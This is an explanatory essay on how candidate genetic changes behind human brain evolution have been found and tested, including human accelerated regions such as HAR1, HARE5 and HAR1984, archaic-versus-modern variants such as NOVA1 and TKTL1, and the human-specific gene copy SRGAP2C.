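Researchers picked FOXP2, ASPM and MYH16 because they already knew something about what each gene does. It is much harder to pick candidates for the changes in gene regulation that King and Wilson suspected in 1975. A geneticist can tell from a gene's sequence which mutations will alter its protein, but has no similar code for predicting what a mutation in an enhancer will do. Song and colleagues report that, in studies of several kinds of vertebrate, more than 80 percent of adaptive DNA changes lie outside protein-coding sequence. If humans are similar, most of the changes that shaped the brain are scattered among tens of millions of differences, most of which do nothing.

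In 2006 Katherine Pollard and her colleagues shortened the list by searching for human accelerated regions (HARs), stretches of DNA that barely changed in other animals but changed quickly in the human line.

### How to find a HAR

In *Forces Shaping the Fastest Evolving Regions in the Human Genome*, Pollard, Salama and colleagues (2006) first lined up the chimpanzee, mouse and rat genomes and kept every stretch of at least 100 letters in which at least 96 percent of positions were identical in all three. Rodents and primates separated so long ago that useless DNA would have changed far more, so these stretches probably have a function. After removing errors, the team had 34,498 stretches, only a fifth of which overlapped the protein-coding parts of genes. They left the human genome out of this step because including it would have excluded the stretches that had changed most in humans.

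Next they tested each stretch for extra human changes. They compared up to 12 vertebrates, including humans but not the three species used in the first step, and fitted two models to the sequences. In the first model, every branch of the family tree changes at the usual relative rate for conserved DNA. The second has one more adjustable number, which lets the human branch alone change faster. The test statistic depends on the ratio

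P(sequences | faster human branch) / P(sequences | usual rates)

An extra adjustable number cannot worsen the fit, so the ratio is never below 1. To learn how high the ratio gets by chance, the team simulated DNA that evolved without human acceleration. They found 202 regions at a cut-off where about one in ten should be false positives, and 49 of these passed a stricter cut-off of one in twenty.

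The region at the top of the list, HAR1, is 118 letters long. Only two of its letters differ between chickens and chimpanzees, whose lines separated about 310 million years ago, but 18 have changed in humans since the split from chimpanzees. According to *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA*, HAR1 should have gained 0.27 changes in that time at its usual slow rate. A stretch of DNA this long with no function would gain about 0.7, or 0.006 per letter. All 18 changes were fixed in the 24 people the researchers checked.

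HAR1 is part of two genes that produce RNA but no protein. One is active in the fetal cortex from about the seventh week, in cells that help arrange neurons into layers. "We don't know what it does," the team's leader, David Haussler, said in Scientific American's *Scientists Identify Gene Difference Between Humans and Chimps* (2006). Seventeen years later, *A Systematic Review of the Human Accelerated Regions in Schizophrenia* still described the functions of both genes as unknown.

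Most HARs have far fewer changes. They average 266 letters and have about 1.7 human changes per 100 letters, compared with 0.2 in chimpanzees, according to *The role of contactin-associated protein-like 2 in neurodevelopmental disease*. A typical HAR therefore has four or five human changes.

### Selection, or a bias in DNA repair?

All 18 changes in HAR1 replaced an A or a T with a G or a C, as did five of the six changes in HAR2, the second region on the list. None of the changes in either region went in the opposite direction. Selection for a better enhancer or RNA would not obviously favor G and C so strongly, but a process called GC-biased gene conversion favors them.

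When the body makes eggs and sperm, the two copies of each chromosome exchange pieces, and a strand from one copy can pair with a strand from the other. Where their letters don't match, the cell's repair machinery replaces A or T with G or C more often than the reverse. A parent with a G on one copy and an A on the other will therefore pass on the G slightly more than half the time. Over many generations the G can spread to everyone, much as a beneficial variant does, even if it is of no use.

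Across all 202 HARs, 57 percent of the changes were from A or T to G or C, compared with the 38 percent predicted by the model for conserved DNA. *A Model-Based Analysis of GC-Biased Gene Conversion* later mapped regions of the genome with traces of biased repair. These regions overlapped only 13 of the 202 HARs, but the 13 included HAR1, HAR2 and HAR3. Kostka, Holloway and Pollard (2018), in *Developmental Loci Harbor Clusters of Accelerated Regions That Evolved Independently*, found the bias in about a quarter of the accelerated regions of five apes. Biased repair thus seems to explain a minority of HARs, including the most strongly accelerated ones.

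Selection may have acted on HAR1 as well. In public data, Pollard and her colleagues found unusually little genetic variation across about 5,000 letters of DNA around it, a longer stretch than gene conversion normally affects. But when they sequenced 6,500 letters around HAR1 directly, they saw no sign of a recent sweep, and they left the question open.

A third explanation is that some of these regions lost their function in humans and began to change freely. Pollard and colleagues thought this unlikely because 201 of the 202 had changed faster than the neutral rate. However, the neutral rate predicts only about 0.6 changes per 100 letters, so a single change puts a 100-letter region above it, and the search had already selected regions with several changes. The comparison therefore makes loss of function very unlikely for HAR1 but not for the more ordinary HARs.

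*Analysis of Human Accelerated DNA Regions Using Archaic Hominin Genomes* (2012) found that changes in HARs tend to cluster in time. Selection could produce such bursts, but so could biased repair, because the places where chromosomes most often exchange pieces move around the genome quickly. It also found that only 8 percent of HAR changes are absent from archaic humans, so most are older than the split from Neanderthals.

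### Other apes have as many

Other apes have their own equivalents of HARs. Kostka and two co-authors applied one method to humans, chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and gibbons. They started from 272,466 stretches of DNA conserved in other mammals, chosen without using ape genomes, and looked for acceleration in each ape. Each species had between 1,601 and 2,389 accelerated regions. Humans and gorillas had the fewest, which the researchers attributed to the better quality of those genomes, since errors can look like changes.

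In all five apes, the accelerated regions tend to lie near genes that control development, particularly of the nervous system. The largest cluster, near a brain-development gene called TENM3, contains 62 regions, including some from every ape. So the number of HARs, like the number of positively selected genes, does not explain why human cognition is unusual, and any contribution they make depends on what particular HARs do.

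### Deleted DNA and new DNA

The HAR method misses conserved DNA that humans have lost and DNA that was never conserved. Human conserved deletions (hCONDELs) cover the first gap. Human ancestor quickly evolved regions (HAQERs) cover the second, because they are the stretches that changed most on the human branch, whether or not they had been conserved before.

| List | Early count | Later counts |
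|---|---|---|
| HARs | 3,171 (several searches) | 312 (against 240 other mammals); 1,674 (with many new primate genomes) |
| hCONDELs | 583 (over 25 letters) | 10,032 (under 31 letters); 930 (over 50 letters) |
| HAQERs | 1,581 | 3,268, then 1,596 |

The three HAR counts differ because researchers choose different species and different cut-offs for "conserved" and "accelerated". A stretch may be conserved among primates but not among mammals in general. Even among stretches that both they and an earlier team had analysed, Kostka and colleagues found that the lists overlapped by only 27 to 63 percent, depending on the team.

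HAQERs matter because about 95 percent of the human genome is not conserved, and new enhancers could have arisen there from DNA that previously did nothing. A HAQER is a window of 500 letters with at least 29 changes since the common ancestor with chimpanzees, where three or four would be normal. The first search used incomplete ape and human genomes. With complete genomes, the list doubled but no longer included 525 of the original regions.

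Luo, Mangan and colleagues (2026), in *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes*, traced much of this instability to using one person's genome to represent all humans. Some of that person's own variants were counted as differences between species. They aligned 20 complete genome copies, eight of them human, and counted only changes already present in the human copies' common ancestor. This left 1,596 regions, covering 0.05 percent of the genome. None of the eight human copies came from an African population, so the list probably still contains some changes that not all humans share.

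HAQERs also have their own confounder, because they lie where mutations are unusually frequent, often in short repeated sequences. Luo and colleagues found more fixed differences in them than in neutral DNA, which suggests ancient selection as well as a high mutation rate. But the same method gives 2,517 such regions for chimpanzees and 2,403 for bonobos, so here too humans are not exceptional.

The lists shorten the search a great deal. The 3,171 HARs contain four or five changes each, for a total of roughly 14,000 changed letters, which is less than 0.1 percent of the 17.5 million on the human branch.

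### From candidates to effects

Many HARs, perhaps almost half, are enhancers. In experiments collected by Kostka and colleagues, 62 of 92 HARs switched on a test gene in mouse or fish embryos, though researchers had chosen those 92 because they looked promising. Seven were known to produce different patterns of activity with the human and chimpanzee sequences. Newer methods test thousands of sequences at once by attaching each to a gene whose activity is easy to measure. Song and colleagues report that 3 to 30 percent of the variants in such tests affect enhancer activity.

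An enhancer that works when attached to a test gene may make little difference in its natural place, where other enhancers may do the same job. Researchers can check this with CRISPR, a tool for cutting or blocking DNA at a chosen position. One team deleted 409 HARs, and 15 of the deletions (3.7 percent) changed how much neural stem cells multiplied. Another team blocked 6,358 stretches of DNA that humans have lost, using cells from a species that still has them. Of these stretches, 20 (0.3 percent) acted as enhancers in stem cells that can form any tissue.

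Rare mutations in HARs contribute to autism, and Song and colleagues write that this association is more robust than the one for conserved brain enhancers in general. This suggests that HARs matter to the brain. But as with the KE family and the evolution of speech, the effects of damage don't show whether the human version of a region does anything the chimpanzee version doesn't. Deleting a HAR in cultured cells doesn't show this either. To find out, researchers have to replace one version with the other.

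### HARE5 and HAR1984

The best-studied swap involves HARE5, an enhancer about 1,200 letters long. It controls FZD8, the gene for a receptor in the Wnt system, a set of cell-to-cell signals that influence whether stem cells keep dividing. In 2015 Boyd and colleagues put the human and chimpanzee versions of HARE5 into mice, each attached to a marker gene. The human version switched the marker on earlier and more strongly in the developing cortex, according to *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*.

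The team then gave mice extra copies of the mouse *Fzd8* gene, controlled by either human or chimpanzee HARE5. With human HARE5, the cells that produce neurons divided faster and the cortex grew larger than in mice with chimpanzee HARE5 or in ordinary mice. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* raised two objections. The mice had extra *Fzd8* activity on top of the normal amount, and the published data did not show how many copies each group had received or where in the genome they had landed. The number of copies or their location could affect the gene's activity, so the difference in cortex size might not have come entirely from the enhancer.

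More recently, researchers made the comparison much more convincing by putting the human HARE5 sequence into mice and swapping the species-specific changes between human and chimpanzee cells. Song and colleagues conclude that HARE5 acts through FZD8 to increase stem cells' capacity to produce neurons, and that it probably contributed to the larger human brain.

Nobody knows how much it contributed, and the size of a mouse's cortex is a poor guide. If an enhancer makes stem cells slightly more likely to renew themselves, the effect compounds with every round of division, and human stem cells go through many more rounds than mouse stem cells do. But other controls on growth in a human fetus might cancel part of the effect.

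HARE5 has 10 changes on the human branch and 6 on the chimpanzee branch, according to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression*. A stretch this long would gain about seven at the neutral rate, so HARE5, the region with the best-demonstrated effect on the brain, has changed only a little more on the human branch than DNA with no function would. HAR1 has 18 changes in a tenth of the length but still has no known function. The number of changes in a region evidently doesn't predict their effect very well.

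In April 2026, Mosti, Liu and colleagues reported a second case in *Species-specific chromatin architecture and neurogenesis mediated by a human enhancer*. They swapped another region, HAR1984, between the two species. Chimpanzee cortical organoids with the human version contained more stem cells and neurons than usual, and human organoids with the chimpanzee version contained fewer. The effect reversed with the direction of the swap, so the editing itself is unlikely to have caused it. Mice with the human version produced more neurons and had a thicker cortex with folds in some places, although a mouse's cortex is normally smooth.

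Mosti and colleagues also found that in human fetal brains the DNA bends so that the enhancer HAR1984 touches two genes, ETV5 and TRA2B. This contact is much weaker in chimpanzee, macaque and mouse cells. ETV5's protein attaches to the human version of the enhancer and regulates it, forming a feedback loop. A few changed DNA letters can thus alter the activity of at least two genes.

Some of the tested HARs concern traits other than cortex size. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025) links one to cognitive flexibility. It also mentions a mouse experiment in which the human version of HAR2 changed a gene's activity in a way that suggests a role in limb evolution. Some important regulatory changes may lie outside HARs. *A cis-acting structural variation at the ZNF558 locus* (Johansson, Brattås and colleagues, 2022) describes a gene that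 is active in human but not chimpanzee forebrain stem cells. Its activity depends on the length of a nearby repeated sequence, which a search for changed letters in conserved DNA would miss.

### A gene that a virus silenced in chimpanzees

HARs, hCONDELs and HAQERs all reflect changes on the human branch. In October 2026, Gerdes, Karlsson and colleagues presented a good candidate from the chimpanzee branch in *Retroviral insertions contributed to the divergence of human and chimpanzee brains*.

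Retroviruses copy themselves into the DNA of the cells they infect. If they infect cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, the viral DNA can pass to later generations. One such virus, PTERV1, left 158 copies in the chimpanzee genome and none in ours. Cells usually shut down viral DNA by attaching small chemical tags to it, a process called methylation, and the tags can spread to neighbouring DNA. Gerdes's team wanted to know whether this spread had silenced any chimpanzee genes.

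The team found 45 genes with a PTERV1 copy inside them, and 10 of these differed in activity between human and chimpanzee brain organoids. The clearest difference was in LINC00662, which makes an RNA that does not code for a protein. The gene is very active in human organoids but inactive in chimpanzee ones, where 6,915 letters of viral DNA sit near its start. When they cut the viral DNA out of chimpanzee stem cells, LINC00662 became active, so the insertion does keep the gene off.

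The silencing's effect on chimpanzee brains is less clear. The team switched LINC00662 off in human organoids, which still formed and grew normally and contained the usual mix of cell types. After 30 days, however, the zone where young neurons grow their fibres had less of a protein found in those neurons' bodies and fibres. A marker of more mature neurons also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. The researchers conclude that LINC00662 helps young neurons extend their fibres.

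If so, its loss should slow chimpanzee neurons at this stage. Yet Marchetto and colleagues had found that chimpanzee neurons grow their dendrites earlier than human ones. The two experiments measured slightly different things, but LINC00662 is unlikely to explain the difference in timing between the species, and other changes may well outweigh its effect.

The outgroups don't show whether the common ancestor used the gene. Gorillas and macaques lack this whole stretch of DNA, and orangutans have a different insertion nearby and no sign of activity in their organoids. But the gene became active again in edited chimpanzee cells, which suggests that it worked until the virus arrived.

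The title's claim about the divergence of brains goes further than these experiments. Gerdes was more careful in an interview with Cockerill (2026), *Tiny Genetic Tweak From An Ancient Virus*, where she said that restoring the gene "does not show that removing it would transform brain development". The Transmitter's *Viral remnant in chimpanzees silences brain gene humans still use* quotes Jason Shepherd, a neurobiologist outside the team, who suggests putting the human gene into mice to find out what it does. A count of human changes would leave out LINC00662, which could contribute to the difference between the two species even though it did not change in the human lineage.

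### Why so few proven cases?

More than twenty years after the first human genome was sequenced, Song and colleagues can name only a handful of cases in which researchers have definitively tied a human-specific change outside genes to any trait. This could support the view that a few changes made the human mind, but it could also mean that researchers have properly tested very few.

The low hit rates in the deletion screens fit the first reading, as does the evidence that many HARs come from biased repair or lost function. But each screen measured only one property in one kind of cell. A HAR that affects how synapses form in a child would have counted as inactive in both screens. If several enhancers do the same job, deleting one may have no visible effect, so researchers would have to delete them together to detect what they do.

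Even at the low rate found in the first screen, about 116 of all 3,171 HARs would affect how neural stem cells multiply, if the 409 screened were typical. This is a rough guess, since the 409 may not be typical and the human changes may have made no difference in some of the 116. But it covers only one of the many processes that build a brain.

Fully testing a single region is slow. Researchers have to find out which gene it controls, in which cells and at what age. They then have to recreate the human changes in animals or cells and detect an effect that may be small or may appear only alongside other human changes. Cells containing both a human and a chimpanzee genome can help narrow the candidates, but most have never been fully tested.

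The changes proven so far are also a biased sample. Researchers start with the most promising regions, and small effects are the easiest to miss, so the first proven changes will tend to have unusually large effects. HARE5 and HAR1984 therefore don't show that most of the important changes had effects as large as theirs.

The handful is therefore better treated as a minimum than an estimate. It already counts against the idea that one regulatory switch enlarged the cortex, because HARE5 and HAR1984 lie near different genes and each increases the production of neurons.

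## What changed after the split from Neanderthals: ancient genomes since 2010

Comparing humans with chimpanzees shows what changed on the human branch, but not when in the past six million years. If the decisive changes came late, there would be far fewer candidates. The archaeologist Richard Klein has defended an extreme version of this idea, in which a mutation about 50,000 years ago reorganised the brain and gave people fully modern language and creativity. Around that time, art and ornaments become much more common in the archaeological record, and modern humans spread from Africa across Eurasia. Critics point to engraved ochre and shell beads in Africa that are tens of thousands of years older. Skulls can't be used to test Klein's idea, because the mutation would have changed the brain's organisation but not its size.

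DNA from archaic humans (Neanderthals and Denisovans) also helps date genetic changes. If they share a human DNA letter that apes lack, the change is probably older than the split between their ancestors and ours. If they have the ape letter and living people don't, it is probably younger. In *The complete genome sequence of a Neanderthal from the Altai Mountains*, Prüfer, Racimo and colleagues (2013) used DNA from the toe bone of a woman who had lived in Siberia to estimate that the split happened roughly 550,000 to 765,000 years ago.

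Both rules have exceptions. Interbreeding could have carried a young variant from one group into the other. A variant could also have existed before the split and then disappeared among the Neanderthals, which would make it look younger than it is.

### A short list that gets shorter

In 2010, researchers published the first draft of the Neanderthal genome, sequenced from bones found in Croatia. They could read the Neanderthal DNA letter at about 3.2 million of the positions that had changed on the human line, and at 88 percent of these, Neanderthals had the human version. Most of the changes that separate us from chimpanzees are therefore older than the split from Neanderthals. The team found only 78 protein-altering changes that seemed to be fixed in living people but absent from Neanderthals.

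Prüfer and colleagues compared a much more accurate Neanderthal genome and a Denisovan genome with data from 1,094 living people. They listed 31,389 single-letter changes that all the living people shared and the archaic genomes lacked. Of these, 96 changed an amino acid and about 3,000 might affect gene activity. Later lists have mostly been shorter.

| List | Archaic genomes | Amino-acid changes |
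|---|---|---|
| 2010 draft | Neanderthal draft | 78 |
| Prüfer and colleagues | one Neanderthal, one Denisovan | 96 |
| Kuhlwilm and Boeckx | two Neanderthals, one Denisovan | 42 |
| Trujillo and colleagues | two Neanderthals, one Denisovan | 61 (fixed or nearly fixed) |

Kuhlwilm and Boeckx (2019), in *A catalog of single nucleotide changes distinguishing modern humans from archaic hominins*, cut the 31,389 changes to 12,027, mainly because they had data on thousands more living people. If a fraction *p* of all copies of the genome still has the archaic letter, the chance that a sample of *n* copies contains none of them is

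(1 − *p*)^*n*

The 1,094 people in the earlier sample had 2,188 copies of the genome, two per person. If one copy in 10,000 carried an archaic letter at a given position, a sample of that size had an 80 percent chance of missing it. A sample of 125,000 people would almost certainly include it.

Sequencing enough people would empty the list, because new mutations keep occurring at every letter of the genome and a few people probably have the archaic letter at almost any position. A change can therefore drop off the list and still be important. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx still found 29,358 positions where more than 99.5 percent of copies have the modern letter, nearly as many as on the earlier list of "fixed" changes.

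The list is also short because there has been little time. A neutral mutation that eventually reaches everyone takes about 4*N* generations on average to do so. With *N* at 10,000, a common estimate for our ancestors' effective population size, and 25 years to a generation, that is a million years, longer than the time since the split. Most mutations from this period have not had time to become fixed without help from selection. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx found more than ten times as many changes above 90 percent frequency as fixed changes. Of those above 90 percent, 647 alter a protein.

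### NOVA1

The best-known experiment on these changes concerns NOVA1, a gene that controls splicing. In splicing, a cell cuts pieces out of the RNA copy of a gene and joins the rest, so one gene can yield several proteins. NOVA1 acts on many genes involved in forming synapses. In modern humans, its protein has the amino acid valine at a position where archaic humans and most other mammals have isoleucine.

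In *Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids alters neurodevelopment*, Trujillo, Rice and colleagues (2021) edited the archaic version of NOVA1 into stem cells from two people and grew cortical organoids from them. These organoids were smaller than unedited ones and had bumpier surfaces. Their stem cells multiplied more slowly, more of their cells died, and 277 genes changed in activity. Their neurons also began firing earlier, according to Scientific American's *Neandertalized ‘Mini Brains’ Yield Clues to Modern Human Uniqueness*. Alysson Muotri, who led the work, speculated that the modern version had slowed neurons' maturation, allowing a more sophisticated brain.

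Tomislav Maricic and colleagues objected in *Comment on "Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1 in cortical organoids"* (2021) that some of the cell lines had lost one copy of the DNA being edited. A cell sometimes repairs a CRISPR cut by deleting the DNA around it. If one copy of the gene is edited and the other is lost, a simple sequencing test detects only the edited letter, and the cell appears to have two archaic copies. The organoids might then have been abnormal because they had too little NOVA1. Herai, Szeto and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Reintroduction of the archaic variant of NOVA1"* (2021) that laboratory tests had failed to confirm most of the alterations.

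Riesenberg, Kanis and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient high-precision homology-directed repair-dependent genome editing by HDRobust*, repeated the edit. Maricic was one of the researchers, so the team was not neutral, but the comparison is informative. With the original editing method, 69 percent of the clones that looked correctly edited or unedited had an abnormal number of copies of the target. A new method that blocks error-prone repair lowered this to 3 percent. Organoids from three archaic clones without this abnormality did not differ in size or shape from organoids with the modern gene.

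The original changes in size and shape therefore probably came from faulty editing. The repeat used cells from only one person and did not compare the neurons' electrical activity, so a subtler effect remains possible. Other researchers now check for the same fault. In *The modern human aryl hydrocarbon receptor is more active when ancestralized*, a study of a different modern human change, ten of 71 edited clones had lost a copy of the target and three more had another editing fault, leaving 58 usable.

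Tajima, Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications*, avoided the organoid dispute by giving mice the modern human amino acid in NOVA1. The mice had brains of normal size for their bodies and did as well as other mice on a test of spatial working memory. The altered protein bound RNA about as strongly as the unaltered version, but 720 splicing events in the midbrain changed. These changes affected four of the 22 genes that databases link to vocal behaviour, when about one would be expected by chance.

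Pups with the modern version called as often as ordinary pups but made fewer calls with upward or multiple jumps in pitch. Adult males with it made more variable high-pitched calls when courting. Mothers showed no preference between recordings of the two kinds of pup. There is no evidence that the changes helped the mice communicate better, and mouse calls are largely innate, whereas people have to learn speech.

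Tajima and colleagues also looked for selection. Only six of 650,058 human sequences lacked the modern version, and they estimated its advantage at 0.082 percent (*p* = 0.019). If each copy raised fitness by that much, the time for the variant to go from 1 to 99 percent of the population would be

2 ln(99) / 0.00082 ≈ 11,200 generations

That is about 280,000 years. The estimate of the advantage is uncertain, but even a value several times larger would mean a slow spread through the species.

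### TKTL1

In 2022 Anneline Pinson, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported that TKTL1, a gene for a metabolic enzyme, has a more direct effect on the number of neurons. The modern version of the enzyme differs from the archaic one by a single amino acid. Adding the modern version to the developing cortex of mice and ferrets increased the number of outer radial glia, stem cells that produce neurons, but adding the archaic version did not. Replacing the modern version with the archaic one in human organoids reduced both the stem cells and the neurons they produce. The team traced the effect to the supply of fatty molecules that the stem cells need to grow their long fibres. Since the gene is especially active in the fetal frontal lobe, they proposed that modern humans produce more neurons there than Neanderthals did.

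Some living people have the archaic version of TKTL1, which is a problem for this proposal that few other claims about archaic brains face. Herai, Semendeferi and Muotri (2023) pointed this out in *Comment on Human TKTL1 implies greater neurogenesis in frontal neocortex* and disputed the conclusion. Tajima and colleagues put the share of carriers at 0.03 to 0.2 percent, which would be about 2 to 16 million people. TKTL1 is on the X chromosome, and men have only one X, so a man who inherits the archaic version has no modern copy to compensate.

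Pinson's team replied that they had shown an effect on the developing brain, and that its consequences for the adult brain were a separate question. That is reasonable, since other genes could make up for a shortage of stem cells later in development. But the carriers have no obvious impairment, which is strong evidence that modern cognition doesn't depend on this change. Brain scans of male carriers and their non-carrier brothers could show whether it has a lasting effect on the frontal lobe.

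### KIF18a, KNL1 and ADSL

Prüfer and colleagues had noticed that five of the 87 proteins with fixed changes were active where the fetal cortex produces its cells. Three of them, KIF18a, KNL1 and SPAG5, help pull chromosomes apart when a cell divides. Felipe Mora-Bermúdez and colleagues tested all six modern human amino acids in these three proteins in 2022.

Researchers first put the modern human amino acids into mice. The three in KIF18a and KNL1 lengthened metaphase, the stage at which chromosomes line up before separating, and stem cells in the developing cortex then made fewer errors in distributing their chromosomes. Human organoids with the archaic amino acids had a shorter metaphase and more errors. These opposite effects from opposite edits in two species are better evidence than the original NOVA1 organoids provided.

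How this affected the brain is less clear. Cells with the wrong chromosomes may die or work badly, but an adult cortex could tolerate some of them, and nobody can count the errors in a Neanderthal fetus. The KNL1 changes also may not separate modern humans from all Neanderthals. *The evolutionary history of human spindle genes includes back-and-forth gene flow* reports that some Neanderthals had a modern-like version of the gene, acquired by interbreeding with relatives of modern humans. Some people outside Africa later got this version back from Neanderthals, a history that a single archaic genome could not have revealed.

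ADSL so far remains on the list. The gene encodes an enzyme used to produce purines, which cells need for DNA and for carrying energy. In 2025 Xiang-Chun Ju, Svante Pääbo and colleagues reported that the amino acid found in modern humans makes the enzyme less stable. In mice with a matching change, the substances the enzyme processes built up, particularly in the brain. Among thirsty mice, females with the change went to get water more often than their littermates, but males did not. Most living people also have variants outside the protein-coding sequence that lower the gene's activity.

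The behaviour of thirsty mice is weak evidence about human cognition. The result could reflect motivation, attention or something else, and an effect in only one sex needs repeating. Neanderthals also had their own change in the same chain of reactions. *Muscle AMP deaminase activity was lower in Neandertals than in modern humans* describes an altered form of the next enzyme in the chain, present in all ten Neanderthal genomes with data at that position. The Neanderthal line kept evolving after the split, so a difference between the two groups may have arisen in Neanderthals rather than in modern humans.

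### Interbreeding and the 50,000-year mutation

Prüfer and colleagues estimate that people outside Africa get about 1.5 to 2.1 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals. Different people have inherited different pieces, creating a natural experiment on many archaic variants at once. If a modern variant were essential to human cognition, the archaic version should be missing from healthy people, and the DNA around it should contain little or no Neanderthal ancestry.

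Some long regions of the modern human genome, including one around FOXP2, contain no archaic DNA. Trujillo and colleagues list three possible causes: the modern variants were advantageous, the archaic variants were harmful, or the archaic DNA disappeared by chance. Harmful variants are a serious possibility because Neanderthals lived in small populations, where selection removes slightly damaging mutations less effectively. The Siberian Neanderthal woman's parents were as closely related as half-siblings, and she had less than a fifth of the genetic variety of a present-day African.

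Kuhlwilm and Boeckx cite evidence that archaic DNA is especially scarce near genes active in some brain regions associated with language and other cognitive functions. Modern and archaic brains therefore probably differed in some way. The evidence doesn't identify a single gene, because a region of the genome without archaic DNA can contain many genes, and archaic DNA is scarce in many regions.

Klein's mutation would have arisen 50,000 years ago, when people had already separated into different populations. Prüfer and colleagues date the split between the ancestors of the San of southern Africa and those of West Africans to 86,000 to 130,000 years ago, and Tajima and colleagues put the San split at around 200,000 years ago. The mutation would have had to cross between these populations and then spread through each of them. Fifty thousand years is about 2,000 generations, which is enough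 time for a new variant with an advantage of roughly 1 percent per copy to reach nearly everyone in a single population.

Migration could have made that possible, but such a recent sweep should still be visible in the DNA of people everywhere. Prüfer and colleagues found 63 regions, containing more than 2,000 fixed or very common changes, where selection had probably acted since the split from archaic humans. *Temporal mapping of derived high-frequency gene variants supports the mosaic nature* also supports a history in which changes arose at different times. Neither result rules out one especially important mutation, but geneticists have no good candidate, and a cultural change 50,000 years ago would not have required such a mutation.

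### What a Neanderthal comparison can't test

Neanderthal brains were already as large as ours, so these late changes did not enlarge the brain. Modern skulls are rounder, and some researchers attribute this to a distinct pattern of brain growth early in life, but a rounder brain isn't necessarily more capable.

Researchers cannot test Neanderthal cognition directly, so they put one archaic variant into a cell whose other genes are modern. Muotri and colleagues acknowledged to Scientific American that such a mixture might produce traits that neither group ever had. This method could also miss variants that have an effect only in combination with others. Most of the experiments test amino acid changes, although Prüfer and colleagues listed about thirty times as many changes that might affect gene activity. Their list of single-letter changes also leaves out duplicated DNA, such as the extra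 copies of the gene BOLA2 that almost all living people have and the archaic genomes lack.

As of 2026, Song and colleagues write that researchers still need to establish which changes since the split were under selection and affected the brain. Kuhlwilm and Boeckx expect these recent differences to be subtler than those that arose earlier on the human line. If they are right, most of what separates human from chimpanzee cognition was already in place more than half a million years ago, and the short list of later changes is little help in estimating how many mutations produced that separation.

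## Genes that only humans have: duplicated genes since 2012

Searches for changed letters miss duplications, much larger mutations in which a chromosome gains a second copy of a stretch of DNA thousands of letters long. If the stretch contains a gene, a single mutation adds a gene to the genome. Several human-specific genes arose this way after the split from chimpanzees and are active in the developing brain. They are an obvious place to look for mutations with large effects, but until about 2012 researchers could not read most of their sequences correctly.

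### How a copy arises, and why early genomes missed it

Many copies arise from errors when matching chromosomes exchange pieces. The genome contains many near-identical repeats, and sometimes a repeat on one chromosome lines up with the wrong repeat on the other. After the exchange, one chromosome has two copies of the DNA between the repeats and the other has none. In most mammals a copy usually ends up beside the original, but in humans and the African apes, copies often lie hundreds of thousands of letters away, according to *Influence of cis-regulatory elements on expression divergence in human segmental duplications* (2026), so a copied gene can come under the control of different enhancers from the original's.

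The geneticist Susumu Ohno argued in 1970 that duplication is a major source of new genes. Because the original gene still performs its function, selection does little to remove mutations from the copy. Most copies accumulate mutations until they no longer work, but a few acquire a new function.

Human-specific copies are usually more than 99 percent identical to the originals. Software that assembled genomes from short fragments often mistook a copy and its original for the maternal and paternal versions of one gene, and merged them. Dennis, Nuttle and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of human-specific neural SRGAP2 genes by incomplete segmental duplication*, avoided this by using DNA from a hydatidiform mole, an abnormal pregnancy in which a sperm fertilises an egg that has lost its nucleus. All of the mole's DNA comes from one sperm, so two slightly different versions of a gene in it must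 be separate genes. The team found about 380,000 letters of chromosome 1 that were missing from the human genome sequence then considered finished, and a previously unknown copy of the gene SRGAP2.

### SRGAP2C: a copy that blocks its parent

SRGAP2 helps neurons migrate and form synapses. It has 22 exons, the pieces that a cell keeps when it splices the gene's RNA. About 3.4 million years ago, a duplication copied the first nine exons to another part of chromosome 1, producing SRGAP2B. Later duplications of SRGAP2B produced SRGAP2C about 2.4 million years ago and SRGAP2D about a million years ago. These estimates depend on when humans and chimpanzees split, so SRGAP2C could be from 2.0 to 2.8 million years old.

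Dennis and colleagues found that only SRGAP2C is likely to matter today. All 661 people whose genomes they examined had the normal two copies, one from each parent, and they found nobody who had lost a copy in a wider search of 7,137 people. SRGAP2B varied from zero to four copies, and three apparently healthy people had none. SRGAP2D has lost two exons and probably makes no working protein.

Charrier, Joshi and colleagues (2012), in *Inhibition of SRGAP2 Function by Its Human-Specific Paralogs Induces Neoteny*, worked out what the shortened protein does. SRGAP2 proteins work in pairs, joined by a section that also bends cell membranes. SRGAP2C's protein has 459 amino acids instead of 1,071 and includes most of this section but none of the others, so it can pair with a full-length protein and disable it. In cultured cells, the full-length protein made the membrane sprout thin protrusions,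 but adding SRGAP2C largely prevented this.

The joining section of SRGAP2C lacks the last 49 amino acids found in its parent's, and five other amino acids have changed. Charrier and colleagues made each alteration separately, and only removing the end turned the section into a blocker. The duplication happened to leave out that end, so the gene could block its parent from the start. If the duplication had included one more exon, the copy probably could not have done so.

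In young mice, neurons carrying SRGAP2C had more dendritic spines than usual, and the spines looked immature, with small heads and long necks. By adulthood the spine heads had reached normal size, but the spines were still more numerous and had longer necks than usual. Spines on human neurons are also denser and have longer necks than those on mouse neurons.

Charrier and colleagues also found this effect without overexpressing a foreign protein, which means making cells produce far more of it than they naturally would. Reliance on overexpression is a common objection to such experiments. Mice with hardly any of their own SRGAP2 developed the same kind of spines, and as adults had about 1.4 times the normal spine density. Young mice with one working copy of the gene were in between. The effect therefore follows from having less working SRGAP2.

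The later amino acid changes seem to matter too. Schmidt, Kupferman and colleagues (2019) found in *The human-specific paralogs SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C differentially modulate SRGAP2A-dependent synaptic development* that SRGAP2C, but not SRGAP2B, caused changes in synapse density that lasted through adulthood.

Better evidence comes from human neurons grafted into the mouse cortex. *Synaptic neoteny of human cortical neurons* reports that the neurons' synapses developed much faster when researchers lowered the activity of SRGAP2B and SRGAP2C. These human copies reduce the amount of the parent protein at synapses, which allows another protein, SYNGAP1, to build up there. The parent protein and SYNGAP1 limit each other, and the balance between them sets the pace of synapse development. Mutations in the SYNGAP1 gene can cause intellectual disability and autism.

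This experiment tested the genes at their natural level in human cells, so overexpression can't explain the result. To measure how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is due to SRGAP2C, researchers would still need to compare the altered human neurons with chimpanzee neurons in the same surroundings.

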